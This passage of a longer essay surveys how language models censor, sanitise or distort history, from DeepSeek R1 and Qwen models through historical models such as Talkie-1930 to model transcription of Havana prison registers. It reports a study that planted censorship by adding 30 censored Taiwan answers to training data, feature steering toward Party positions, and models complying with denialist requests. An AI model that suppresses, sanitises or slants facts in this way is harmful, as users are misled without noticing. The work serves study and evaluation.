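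That collection cannot show how often R1 censors its answers, because it contains only censored ones. To measure this, the researchers put 30 new questions to R1 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every answer on 66 of them. The lowest rate, 67 per cent, was for the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine of 1959–61. The Communist Party has admitted since 1981 that the campaign was a mistake, which may explain why R1 censored fewer answers about it.

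Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found much less censorship. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each taken from articles that Chinese censors had removed. It gave no answer on 12 topics, and on another 72 its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words, making 13 per cent in total. The figure is low partly because Qiu and colleagues counted only answers that dropped the subject entirely. A recited paragraph about Taiwan would not count as censored, because it contains the word "Taiwan".

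### Filters in the app and training in the model

A chatbot may censor an answer because of how the developer trained the model, or because a separate program filters the questions and answers. R1's parameters are public, so researchers can run the model on their own computers without DeepSeek's filters. Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still censors answers when run this way, so the censorship must come from the parameters.

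Filters leave different signs, such as error messages and interrupted answers. For four of Qiu and colleagues' topics, DeepSeek's server returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Censored Planet, a University of Michigan laboratory that studies internet censorship, describes a case in which a filter on Baidu's chatbot blocked an answer about the Cultural Revolution after the model had begun to write it.

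A downloaded model runs without the company's filter but keeps whatever the developer trained into its parameters. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. They censored no more than 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 questions. V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13 per cent. DeepSeek therefore probably added much of the censorship during R1's post-training.

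Training DeepSeek's model to censor answers would not have taken many examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests hardly fell. It also began to censor other subjects that are sensitive in China.

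### A feature for official positions

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that censored models sometimes correctly answer questions about forbidden subjects, which suggests that they have stored the facts but suppress them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found part of the mechanism inside a model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

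A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a second program to break these numbers into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular kind of text. They ran it on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B together and reserved some of the features for patterns found in only one of the two models.

One of the features found only in Qwen was linked to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers changed its strength while Qwen answered 30 questions. Strengthening it made the answers more like official propaganda, and weakening it made them less so. The same change had almost no effect on Llama, but Llama had its own feature that produced assertions of American superiority when strengthened.

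The researchers found a similar Party feature in a small DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this may not be a fully independent finding. They did not examine the full R1, and they make no claim about whether the features come from deliberate training or from the text the models learned from.

Pretraining text could explain some of it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, who found that models rate a government more favourably in its national language if the country's media are tightly controlled. Models learn such a language partly from state media, so a developer could pass on official positions without meaning to.

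### Chinese models in 2026

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of political questions to models from several countries for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models generally answered but often endorsed the government's position. In one exception, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, said that China violates human rights and described the evidence. The Chinese models were more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese.

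Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, followed this change through four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can interpret pictures. They showed each model photographs of sensitive subjects, or named the subjects, and counted how often it refused to answer and how often it promoted the official version.

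| Model | Refused | Promoted the official version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

One answer in the wider study described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue, near Tiananmen Square, as a military parade that conveyed national pride. Another language model counted the slanted answers and missed more than half of those that human experts identified in a sample, so the real rates may be higher. But the newer models' answers were about four times as long, which gave them more room for a slanted phrase. All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

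Models from Chinese companies differ greatly in how willing they are to write claims critical of China. Quelle and colleagues asked models to write social-media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts and on 50 well-documented critical claims, including one about the violent suppression of the 1989 protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the uncontroversial requests but only 18 per cent of the critical ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with 88 and 24 per cent. Its second figure was low partly because Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied with 99 and 92 per cent.

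American models can also be more cautious about repressive governments. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board ran tests from Australia on ten models, most of them American. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent of those about freer countries.

A chatbot can even deny events that the government acknowledges. Rediff's *'Nothing Happened At Tiananmen Square In June 1989'* quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's laws on state threats. When Hall pressed Qwen 3 about its own mention of a military deployment, it replied that none had occurred at the square on 4 June, citing "Chinese government records and academic consensus". This was wrong about the official position as well as the event, because the Chinese government has never hidden the deployment and in 1989 publicly praised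 the soldiers for putting down what it called a counter-revolutionary rebellion.

It is unclear how hard such training is to undo. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove official positions from products built on Chinese models. But Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the American laboratory Nous Research retrained a recent Qwen model and cut its share of propaganda-like answers from 22 to 1 per cent.

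### A test on 500 contested events

Many other governments and political movements have denied or played down atrocities. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions in a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo. For each event they wrote a factual account and a denialist one based on documented claims. In the factual account of the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, for example, a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Urals, contaminating villages and leading to evacuations, and Soviet officials concealed what had happened. In the denialist account, it was a small industrial accident and the reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies.

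A language model then turned every event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a fact check. The researchers gave these 5,500 requests to five mid-sized models. Three AI judges compared each answer with the two accounts and decided by majority whether it was closest to the factual one. The researchers repeated the test with requests for the denialist version. The table gives the share of answers that were not closest to the factual account.

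| Model | Neutral request | Request for the denialist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The DeepSeek model in this table is one of the six smaller models that censored almost nothing in Naseh and colleagues' test. It is not R1, so its result does not show how R1 would have done.

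The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. One judge failed 8 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral requests and another failed 28 per cent. The ranking is more reliable, since all three judges put Grok-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last.

Some of the failures are probably ignorance. On neutral requests, the models failed 38 per cent of the time on events in Guinea but only 11 per cent of the time on events in Germany, although Germany's include the Holocaust, one of the most persistently denied events in history. Far more people have written in English about Nazi Germany than about Guinea under its first president, Sékou Touré. Ortu and colleagues also show a museum label in which a model invented a burst dam instead of describing the Kyshtym disaster. The request had mentioned only "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, and the model filled the gap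 with an invention rather than repeating Soviet denials.

### Sanitised answers

Few answers to neutral requests denied an event outright. A more common failure was sanitisation, in which an answer mentions an event but softens or omits its worst facts. Here is a museum label that would sanitise Kyshtym:

> In 1957 an accident at an industrial plant in the Urals affected several nearby communities. The authorities moved residents to new homes, and scientists later used the area to study the environment.

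Both sentences are accurate, but a visitor would not learn from them that there had been an explosion, that it spread radiation, or that the government hid it. Ortu and colleagues give shorter examples, such as calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" or a famine caused by the state "agricultural difficulties".

The judges sorted the failed answers by type. Sanitisation accounted for 54.5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, 49.2 per cent of the DeepSeek model's and 44.3 per cent of Mistral's. Ortu and colleagues call sanitisation the main failure of every model they tested, but Grok-3-mini's most common failure was false balance, which treats the factual and denialist accounts as equally valid. Between 0.8 and 4.2 per cent of the failures presented the denialist account as true.

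These are percentages of failures, so they need converting to show how often a user would meet a sanitised answer. For GPT-4.1-mini the calculation is

$$0.115 \times 0.545 \approx 0.063$$

or about one answer in 16. For Mistral-7B it is about one in seven.

Social-media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches produced the most failures, while fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. A label has about 80 words and a post has 280 characters, so the model has to leave things out. A speech has more room, but it is meant to honour people, and a model has probably learned from real speeches that speakers at memorials seldom dwell on who did the killing. A fact check gives the model specific claims to verify, which makes the worst facts hard to avoid. Ortu and colleagues suggest similar reasons but did not test them. Debates are different because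 the prompt calls for arguments on both sides.

Nobody scored human-written labels and speeches in the same way. Curators also leave things out, and some museums answer to the governments whose crimes they describe. The results therefore show which requests are riskier for a model, but not whether a model sanitises more than a curator would.

### Requests for a denialist account

In the second round, the requests pushed for the denialist version, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against false accusations. Every model complied most of the time. This does not necessarily mislead the person who asks, who may be a teacher who wants an imitation of Soviet propaganda for a lesson or a novelist who needs a character who believes it. The text is more likely to mislead people who later find it on a web page without the request that produced it.

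Refusing all such requests would also prevent legitimate uses. A model could write the requested speech and add a note about what happened, though anyone who wanted to deceive readers could delete the note.

No professional historians took part in HistoricalMisinfo. The researchers chose the events and wrote the reference accounts themselves, mostly from English-language or Western academic sources, and 84 per cent of the events came from seven countries. Five graduate students checked a sample of only 30 answers, and the AI judges' majority matched theirs in 86 per cent of cases. The models tested were not the strongest available, so the rates may not apply to current leading models. Because the test examines only finished answers, it cannot separate the effects of training data from those of post-training. Separating them would require running the test on the same model before and after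 post-training, as Tam did with Llama, using unfinished sentences.

### Omissions that readers can notice

Readers can tell from a refusal that something is missing, and they can look elsewhere. Those who recognise the language of official statements can also take the recited answer about Taiwan as a warning. A sanitised answer gives no such sign. Yang and colleagues tried to detect both kinds of omission automatically by searching for words typical of refusals. The search found 73 per cent of the refusals but only 4.6 per cent of the answers that promoted the official version.

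A false statement can be easier to catch than an omission, as a study by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu shows. RMF24's *Chińskie AI cenzuruje konkretne treści. Oto wyniki najnowszego badania* reports that they put 145 political questions to nine models, four of them Chinese. One answer called Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist, a mistake that anyone who looked him up would find. When asked about internet censorship, the Chinese chatbots left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites in China. According to Digi24, they said instead that the authorities manage the internet in accordance with the law. A reader who had never heard of the Great Firewall would have no reason to search for it.

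Refusals may give later historians evidence of what a government wanted to hide. Qiu and colleagues drew their topics from deleted articles because deletions offer the same kind of evidence. A sanitised answer is also evidence, but only to someone who can compare it with a fuller account.

Soviet editors tried a similar omission in print. After the secret-police chief Lavrenty Beria was executed in 1953, subscribers to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* received replacement pages, partly about the Bering Sea, with instructions to cut out his entry. Historians can still see the change because some libraries kept the original pages. People who downloaded R1 in 2025 can likewise compare its answers with those of later models. A company that runs a closed model can replace it without giving anyone a copy of the old one, leaving only the answers that users happened to save as evidence of what changed.

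## Talkie-1930 and other models trained only on old text

ChatGPT and R1 learned about 1919 mostly from text that people wrote long afterwards, so later judgements and omissions can affect any answer they give about it. A historical language model should avoid this problem, because its developers pretrain it only on text written before a chosen date. In April 2026, a small nonprofit project released Talkie-1930, then the largest such model. Its training data was almost entirely old English-language print, more than anyone could read in dozens of lifetimes. If a language model could stand in for the record of a period, Talkie would be a likely candidate.

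### Asking a modern model to pretend

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested a much cheaper alternative to training a model on old text: asking an ordinary chatbot to write like someone from the period. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to estimate when prose was written placed most of the continuations around the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. Passages from GPT-1914, a small model the researchers pretrained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the real books' dates closely but made less sense.

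The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 period passages and their continuations, and its output fooled the dating program. For a separate test with human experts, they fine-tuned the same small model on about 200 period passages, each paired with a question, at a cost of $29.50. The experts had to pick the passage from a real book out of four unlabelled answers to a question. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, and one of the two ordinary models' answers 14 per cent. The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might need a model pretrained on old text.

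*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares the hindsight of modern language models to that of historians. A historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and prompting cannot remove that knowledge from a model either.

### What went into Talkie

Talkie has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and law reports. Copyright determined the 1930 cutoff. Many works published in the United States that year became free to use on 1 January 2026, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*.

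Software had to read all of this text from scanned pages, so some of the record was lost or altered before training started. Older software makes many mistakes. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, it turned "Munchkins" into "unchkins" and broke other words into strings of symbols. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on such output reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI-based software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into its transcriptions of old pages.

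To test the cutoff, the team measured how many bits Talkie needed to encode nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The number rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Events that appear in the training text should be easier to predict, so the rise is good evidence that the model lacks most knowledge of later events.

### How later knowledge leaks in

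Some later knowledge got through. A library may have misdated a modern book, or an editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. The Talkie team filtered its collection with a program that looked for telltale word sequences, but an earlier, smaller version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list several New Deal laws. The released model contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

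*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces two leaks of post-1913 text to library catalogue dates. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, yet it produced answers about the foundation of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Catalogues can date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 passed the filter.

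Leaks are rare in both models. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cutoff, Talkie's answers showed real knowledge of the event only 0.9 per cent of the time, and TypewriterLM's no more than 0.6 per cent. But even a few leaks make successful predictions hard to trust. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie described a second world war as unlikely but listed China and Japan among the possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The answer may reflect what well-informed people already feared in 1930, or later text in the training data, and the only way to find out is to search that data. Leaked attitudes would be even harder to trace than leaked events.

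### Etiquette manuals and help from Claude

A model trained only on old print has no chatbot conversations to learn from. Ordinary post-training examples would teach it modern facts and manners, so the Talkie team made its own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. But later training used modern models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Talkie's answers, and their average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this graded training, an earlier version of Talkie began to answer in lists like those on a modern website. In the last round, Talkie was trained on selected conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6.

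TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, accepting an example answer only if every word came from the pre-1913 passage it was based on, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions itself and produced another 287,860 examples.

This strictness may have made TypewriterLM less useful. Luo and colleagues described events from before each model's cutoff and asked what had happened and when. Talkie gave the right year and other correct details for 34.5 per cent of them, and TypewriterLM for 6.2 per cent. Talkie is also nearly twice as large and was trained on about five times as much text, so the post-training may not explain much of the gap. But Talkie got only 2.9 per cent right before any post-training. It had probably stored most of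 the facts by then but could not yet produce them when asked, though the conversations with Claude may have supplied a few.

Post-training also affected the period Talkie seems to come from. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested it before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. Breen thinks the etiquette books gave the chatbot late Victorian manners, even though the underlying model has plenty of information about the 1920s.

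Training separate models with different cutoffs would give a historian more control over the date. The History LLMs project at the University of Zurich has built Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models. daily.dev lists their cutoffs as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A historian could ask the 1929 and 1933 versions the same question about Germany and compare the answers, though some differences would be accidents of training. Outside English, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

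### Testing models against real texts

Chronologic, the benchmark that Underwood and colleagues published in September 2026, is the best available test of how well these models represent the past. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question specifies a context that the answer should suit. For example, one asks what happens to the soul after death, and its context is *The Theosophical Forum*, a New York religious periodical, in 1903. An orthodox Christian answer from the same period would be wrong. When the researchers deliberately attached the wrong contexts to the questions, GPT-5.4's score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

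The benchmark scores models in two ways. The first, likelihood, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a real historical answer and to those of several wrong ones. For example, an 1888 medical textbook states, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote that "the primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation". The phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960 and, unlike "the real cause", allows for other causes. A model that reflects the prose of 1888 should assign a higher probability to the textbook's sentence.

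Talkie did best on this test. Without post-training, it gave the real answer the highest probability on 39.5 per cent of questions about missing sentences or phrases. Its developers also trained a model with the same design on modern web pages, and that model scored 18.2 per cent. On questions requiring a whole passage, the figures were 24.9 and 13.6 per cent. Talkie's overall lead was narrow, though, and Underwood and colleagues do not think any of the models is accurate enough yet for research that relies on its probabilities.

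The second method has the model write its own answer. A judge can mark a simple factual answer right or wrong, but there are many acceptable ways to write a paragraph for a ladies' magazine of 1871. For the harder questions, Claude Sonnet 5 therefore compared each answer with several reference answers, two at a time. The researchers used the results to give every answer a strength, θ, such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

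An answer that is one point stronger than another should win 73 per cent of the time.

One question was whether rifled cannon would replace the older smooth-bore guns in American coastal forts, from the viewpoint of an army engineer in 1861. Two genuine passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, while GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, or about 16 points out of 100. It probably lost because it assumed that rifled guns would prevail once the technology matured, which was still in doubt in 1861.

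Underwood and colleagues chose a scale on which the average genuine answer scores 90. Without that choice it would have scored between 33 and 65, so a score of 72 does not mean that an answer is 80 per cent as good as a genuine one. Differences between models are easier to interpret. For every ten points between two models, human readers prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about five percentage points more often than chance.

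These are the scores for answers that the models wrote themselves:

| Model | Missing text | Writing a passage | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Anthropic's models are missing because its Claude models were the judges.

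### Why the two scores disagree

The two methods partly tested different models. Likelihood is hard to measure meaningfully for closed models or models that reason before they answer, so GPT-6 Astra has no likelihood score to compare with Talkie's.

Scoring well on likelihood and writing answers also require different abilities. To score well on likelihood, a model only has to assign real period prose a higher probability than the alternatives, and Talkie was trained on little else. It does not have to understand complicated instructions. To write its own answer, Talkie has to interpret the question, keep track of the context and compose a sensible response, and its post-training was too limited for that. It often failed even to supply a missing clause.

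Reasoning models have the opposite strengths to models trained only on old text. They may assign a higher probability to modern phrasing, but they can draft an answer, identify what is wrong with it and try again until they have a good passage. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to the genuine ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect this kind of self-criticism may produce convincing historical chatbots sooner than training on old text alone.

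A student would therefore do better talking to GPT-5.6, but likelihood matters more for some kinds of research. A historian could take a piece of advice from a conduct book of 1910 and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country or kind of book. For that, the model has to reflect how common different statements were, not just produce one plausible answer.

### Thees, thous and very pious women

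GPT-4o could not convincingly imitate 1913 prose, but this problem has largely gone away. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the style of the requested date, compared with 87.7 for Talkie. Talkie's training text covers the whole century, but training on it does not teach the model to distinguish the styles of different decades, and its answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average.

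The remaining fault in the newest models is that they exaggerate whatever makes the past look strange to people now. When they write nineteenth-century fiction, their characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not have. Underwood and colleagues call this "Wardour Street" style, an old term for fake antique English, named after a London street of antique dealers. The models also make female characters too pious. Asked for a "Victorian" opinion, they tend to bring up propriety as if everyone in 1876 had agreed about it.

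Models can also caricature the past by leaving out detail. Claude Opus 5 was asked to find the fakes among sentences about sleeves from a ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It pointed to one that named no fabric or sleeve shape and ended by calling the effect "light and graceful". A genuine sentence listed piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace without commenting on the effect. A historian of the textile trade could learn nothing from the fake, though it would be good enough for a costume drama.

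### Surviving print and past minds

A perfect score on Chronologic would still show only that a model can imitate published writing. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that such models represent surviving texts and do not simulate the minds or populations of the past. The result depends on who could write, which kinds of writing reached print and what libraries kept. Breen's tests of Talkie are consistent with this argument. When he asked 70 copies about their age, profession and home, the people they described were overwhelmingly men and surprisingly often Londoners, with occupations such as physician and journalist.

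Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it refused on the grounds that the association would harm the child. Poibeau proposes a ladder of claims, which he calls textual, discursive and population-level, and the answer shows why they need separating:

- A textual claim might be that such statements are common in surviving English print.
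- A discursive claim might be that writers on education could defend segregation without expecting much opposition from their readers.
- A population-level claim would be that people in 1930 did not want Black professors to teach their children.

Talkie's answer is some evidence for the first claim, but Claude helped shape how Talkie answers, so a historian would still need to search the books. For the second, the historian would need to find out who wrote such things and for whom. The third does not follow, because nearly 12 million Black Americans were alive in 1930 and few of them had published anything. Even published writers disagreed. W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black professor, had been attacking segregation in books and magazines for decades.

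Polay and colleagues blame the choice of material. The developers used print that was easy to get, left out handwriting and other languages, and have not released their training data. Polay and colleagues report that Farr asked the developers five months before the release how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps. According to their account, the developers considered this outside the project's scope for the time being. The developers describe adding more languages as a high priority. But much of what the critics want does not exist as machine-readable text, because nobody has transcribed most digitised manuscripts.

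The critics also want stronger safeguards against bigoted answers. These would protect casual users, but they would also impose more modern values on the answers and hide the bigotry in the print of the period. Talkie's website now covers some answers with a notice that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues suggest that the notice explain instead that an answer is probably incomplete and reflects a narrow perspective, which seems more useful than stronger safeguards. Releasing the list of sources would help historians even more, and TypewriterLM's developers have already done this for their corpus.

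Göttlich and colleagues are more hopeful and describe historical models as tools for reconstructing past "thought worlds". They also report a warning from Ahmad, a participant at their workshop, that such models condense archives shaped by colonial power and by unequal survival and digitisation. The two positions are compatible if the models reconstruct only the thought worlds of people whose words were printed.

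### Breen's ranking of uses

Breen ranks the possible uses of these models from worst to best. The worst is replacing historical sources, since he thinks the models can only offer new ways to explore those sources. The second worst is a chatbot that pretends to be Lincoln. A model trained on Lincoln's speeches has no access to his private thoughts, so its answer to a question about his depression will be fiction.

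One use Breen favours is exploring what historians call mental furniture, the authorities, vocabulary and associations that people of a period took for granted. Luo and colleagues made a small start by asking TypewriterLM about words whose meaning changed with industrialisation, and it produced both older and newer senses. Breen ranks counterfactual questions higher, such as what probability a model with a 1911 cutoff assigns to a world war, and the study of genre higher still. To study genre, he suggests post-training the same base model on the records of London's Old Bailey court and comparing its answers with those of a model trained on etiquette manuals.

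Breen's favourite use is simulating ordinary people. Researchers could create a thousand simulated French peasants, artisans and priests from real wills, parish registers and court testimony, and have them debate whether to overthrow the king. Breen accepts that this would not reveal what happened in 1789. On Poibeau's ladder, however, it is the riskiest of the uses Breen favours, because the result would look like a survey of a population. Even with characters based on these records, the debate would come from a model that learned to argue from print. Studying a period's common ideas and assumptions, or its genres, is safer because those subjects concern texts to begin with.

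### If the books were lost

If every book, newspaper and scan from before 1931 disappeared, Talkie could preserve at most about a twentieth of its training text, even if it stored nothing else. This estimate assumes 3.6 bits per parameter, the rough capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in small models. At that capacity, Talkie could store about 47 billion bits, or 0.18 bits for each token of its training text. That is roughly ten times the average for Llama 3.1 70B, but English prose needs about four bits per token at Shannon's rate.

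Historians could still recover the language's grammar, spelling and much of its vocabulary, and learn how patents, sermons and letters of condolence were written. They could also learn which opinions educated writers expressed without embarrassment. This would be very valuable if the civilisation were otherwise lost.

The history of events would be much patchier. Talkie's 34.5 per cent came from questions that already described the event, and Luo and colleagues had kept only events that a modern model could explain. For another 19 per cent, Talkie gave correct information but the wrong year or none. It would probably do worse on little-known people and places. Asking the same question many times would help expose invented dates, which are likely to change between attempts, but Talkie would repeat a mistake that many old newspapers had printed.

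TypewriterLM would not provide much confirmation of Talkie's answers, because nearly 98 per cent of its text comes from Harvard's digitised books, which were also one of Talkie's sources. Where the two models agree, historians would often have to count them as one source, like chroniclers who copied the same chronicle. Talkie would also fill gaps in the record with likely words, so historians could not learn much from what is missing. In a ministry's files, a gap can show that someone destroyed records or never kept them.

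Talkie might be most useful if a fragment of old writing later turned up. Valla exposed a forgery because he knew which words did not belong in a Roman decree, and a reader could use Talkie's probabilities to spot a phrase like "primary driver" in a text supposedly from 1888. But someone would have to decide how improbable a phrase must be to count against a document. Underwood and colleagues trained a dating program on 66,000 passages of known date and calibrated it with about 43,000 more, but in this case the texts those passages came from would be gone.

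## The Havana prison registers: a model used to read the originals

Talkie's training data left out handwriting, but current models can read photographs of old manuscripts. Historians have begun to use these models to read records that no one had time to go through. One team is using a model to transcribe the logbooks of the Real Cárcel, the royal prison of Havana when Cuba was a Spanish colony. The transcriptions also lose information, but the team can check them against photographs of the pages.

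### The logbooks and the workflow

The logbooks list thousands of men, women and children, free and enslaved, many of whom left little other trace. An entry gives a prisoner's name, age, legal condition and alleged offence, the authority that made the arrest, and what happened afterwards. According to the Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana's Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*, the paper is acidic and brittle, the ink is corroding, and the books are kept in a room without climate control.

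In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026) describes how Yaimara Izaguirre of the University of Havana photographed the prison registers page by page, in a country where power cuts can last for days. The twelve volumes contain tens of thousands of pages, and the other three project leaders work in Glasgow, so the team uses a model to transcribe the clerks' handwriting.

The team assumes that the model will make mistakes, so each page gets two independent readings. The database records a confidence level for every field, since a prisoner's age may be clear when the surname is a guess. It stores what is on the page and what someone has inferred from context in separate fields. Corrections don't overwrite earlier readings, so later historians can see what changed. Every value also carries the name and version of the model that produced it, the date, and whether a person has verified it. The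 machine's text therefore has a provenance, unlike an answer from a chatbot's parameters. People still make any decision that would change the meaning of an entry.

### Silent omissions

The model is fast and mostly accurate, but Sanjurjo found that it typically errs by leaving something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the short line that records a prisoner's death. Inventing text is less typical. Sanjurjo gives no counts, so this is a historian's judgement from a year of working with the transcriptions almost daily.

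Suppose an entry says that a man called José entered the prison on 4 March, accused of theft, and a note in the margin adds that he died in May. The transcription omits only the note. Checkers usually look for each word of the transcription on the page. This would expose an invented detail, but it misses the omission because every word in the transcription is on the page. To catch the omission, they have to check every mark on the page against the transcription, which takes almost as long as transcribing the page by hand.

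The usual measure of accuracy hardly registers the loss either. The character error rate is

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of characters that the model has substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number in a correct transcription. The note "murió en el hospital el 4 de mayo" (died in the hospital on 4 May) has 33 characters. If the page has 2,000, leaving the note out adds 1.65 percentage points to the error rate. Modernising one letter in each of 33 old spellings would add the same amount, and nobody would be misled about whether José was alive.

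Omissions like these can also bias statistics. Deaths and second offences come after admission, so a model that skips late additions will omit them more often than details recorded at admission. If 80 of 1,000 prisoners died and the model dropped a quarter of the death notes, the database would show 60 deaths and a plausible-looking mortality of 6 per cent instead of 8.

Sanjurjo's team also asked models to write biographies of the prisoners. However the researchers worded the request, the biographies drifted towards a story of adversity, striving and redemption, whereas the logbooks are full of repeat offences, transfers, fever and release without comment. A second offence or a death in prison would spoil a story of redemption, and the transcriptions tend to omit such facts. A biography written from an unchecked transcription could therefore both lack these facts and drift towards redemption.

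### How to find what is missing

Human copyists leave things out too. A scribe's eye often jumped from one word to the same word a few lines down, and editors find the gap by comparing manuscripts. Comparing two readings of a logbook page works in the same way, and it can even give an estimate of what both readings missed. Say the first reading of a volume contains 90 marginal notes and the second contains 80, of which 72 are in both. The second reading caught 72 of the first one's 90 notes, or 80 per cent. If it caught 80 per cent of all the notes, there must be

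$$\frac{90 \times 80}{72} = 100$$

Together, the two readings contain 98 distinct notes, so about two are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation works only if the two readings miss notes independently. If the volume has another ten notes that are too faint for either reading, the estimate is still 100 when the true number is 110. Two models may well miss the same notes. Humphries (2026), in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, compared three models' transcriptions of 10,060 words of English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The main transcription, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had 139 errors, leaving aside capitals and punctuation. At least one of the other two models disagreed with it in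 374 places. A person who checked only those places, about 4 per cent of the text, could find 106 of the errors but would miss the other 33, where all three models agreed.

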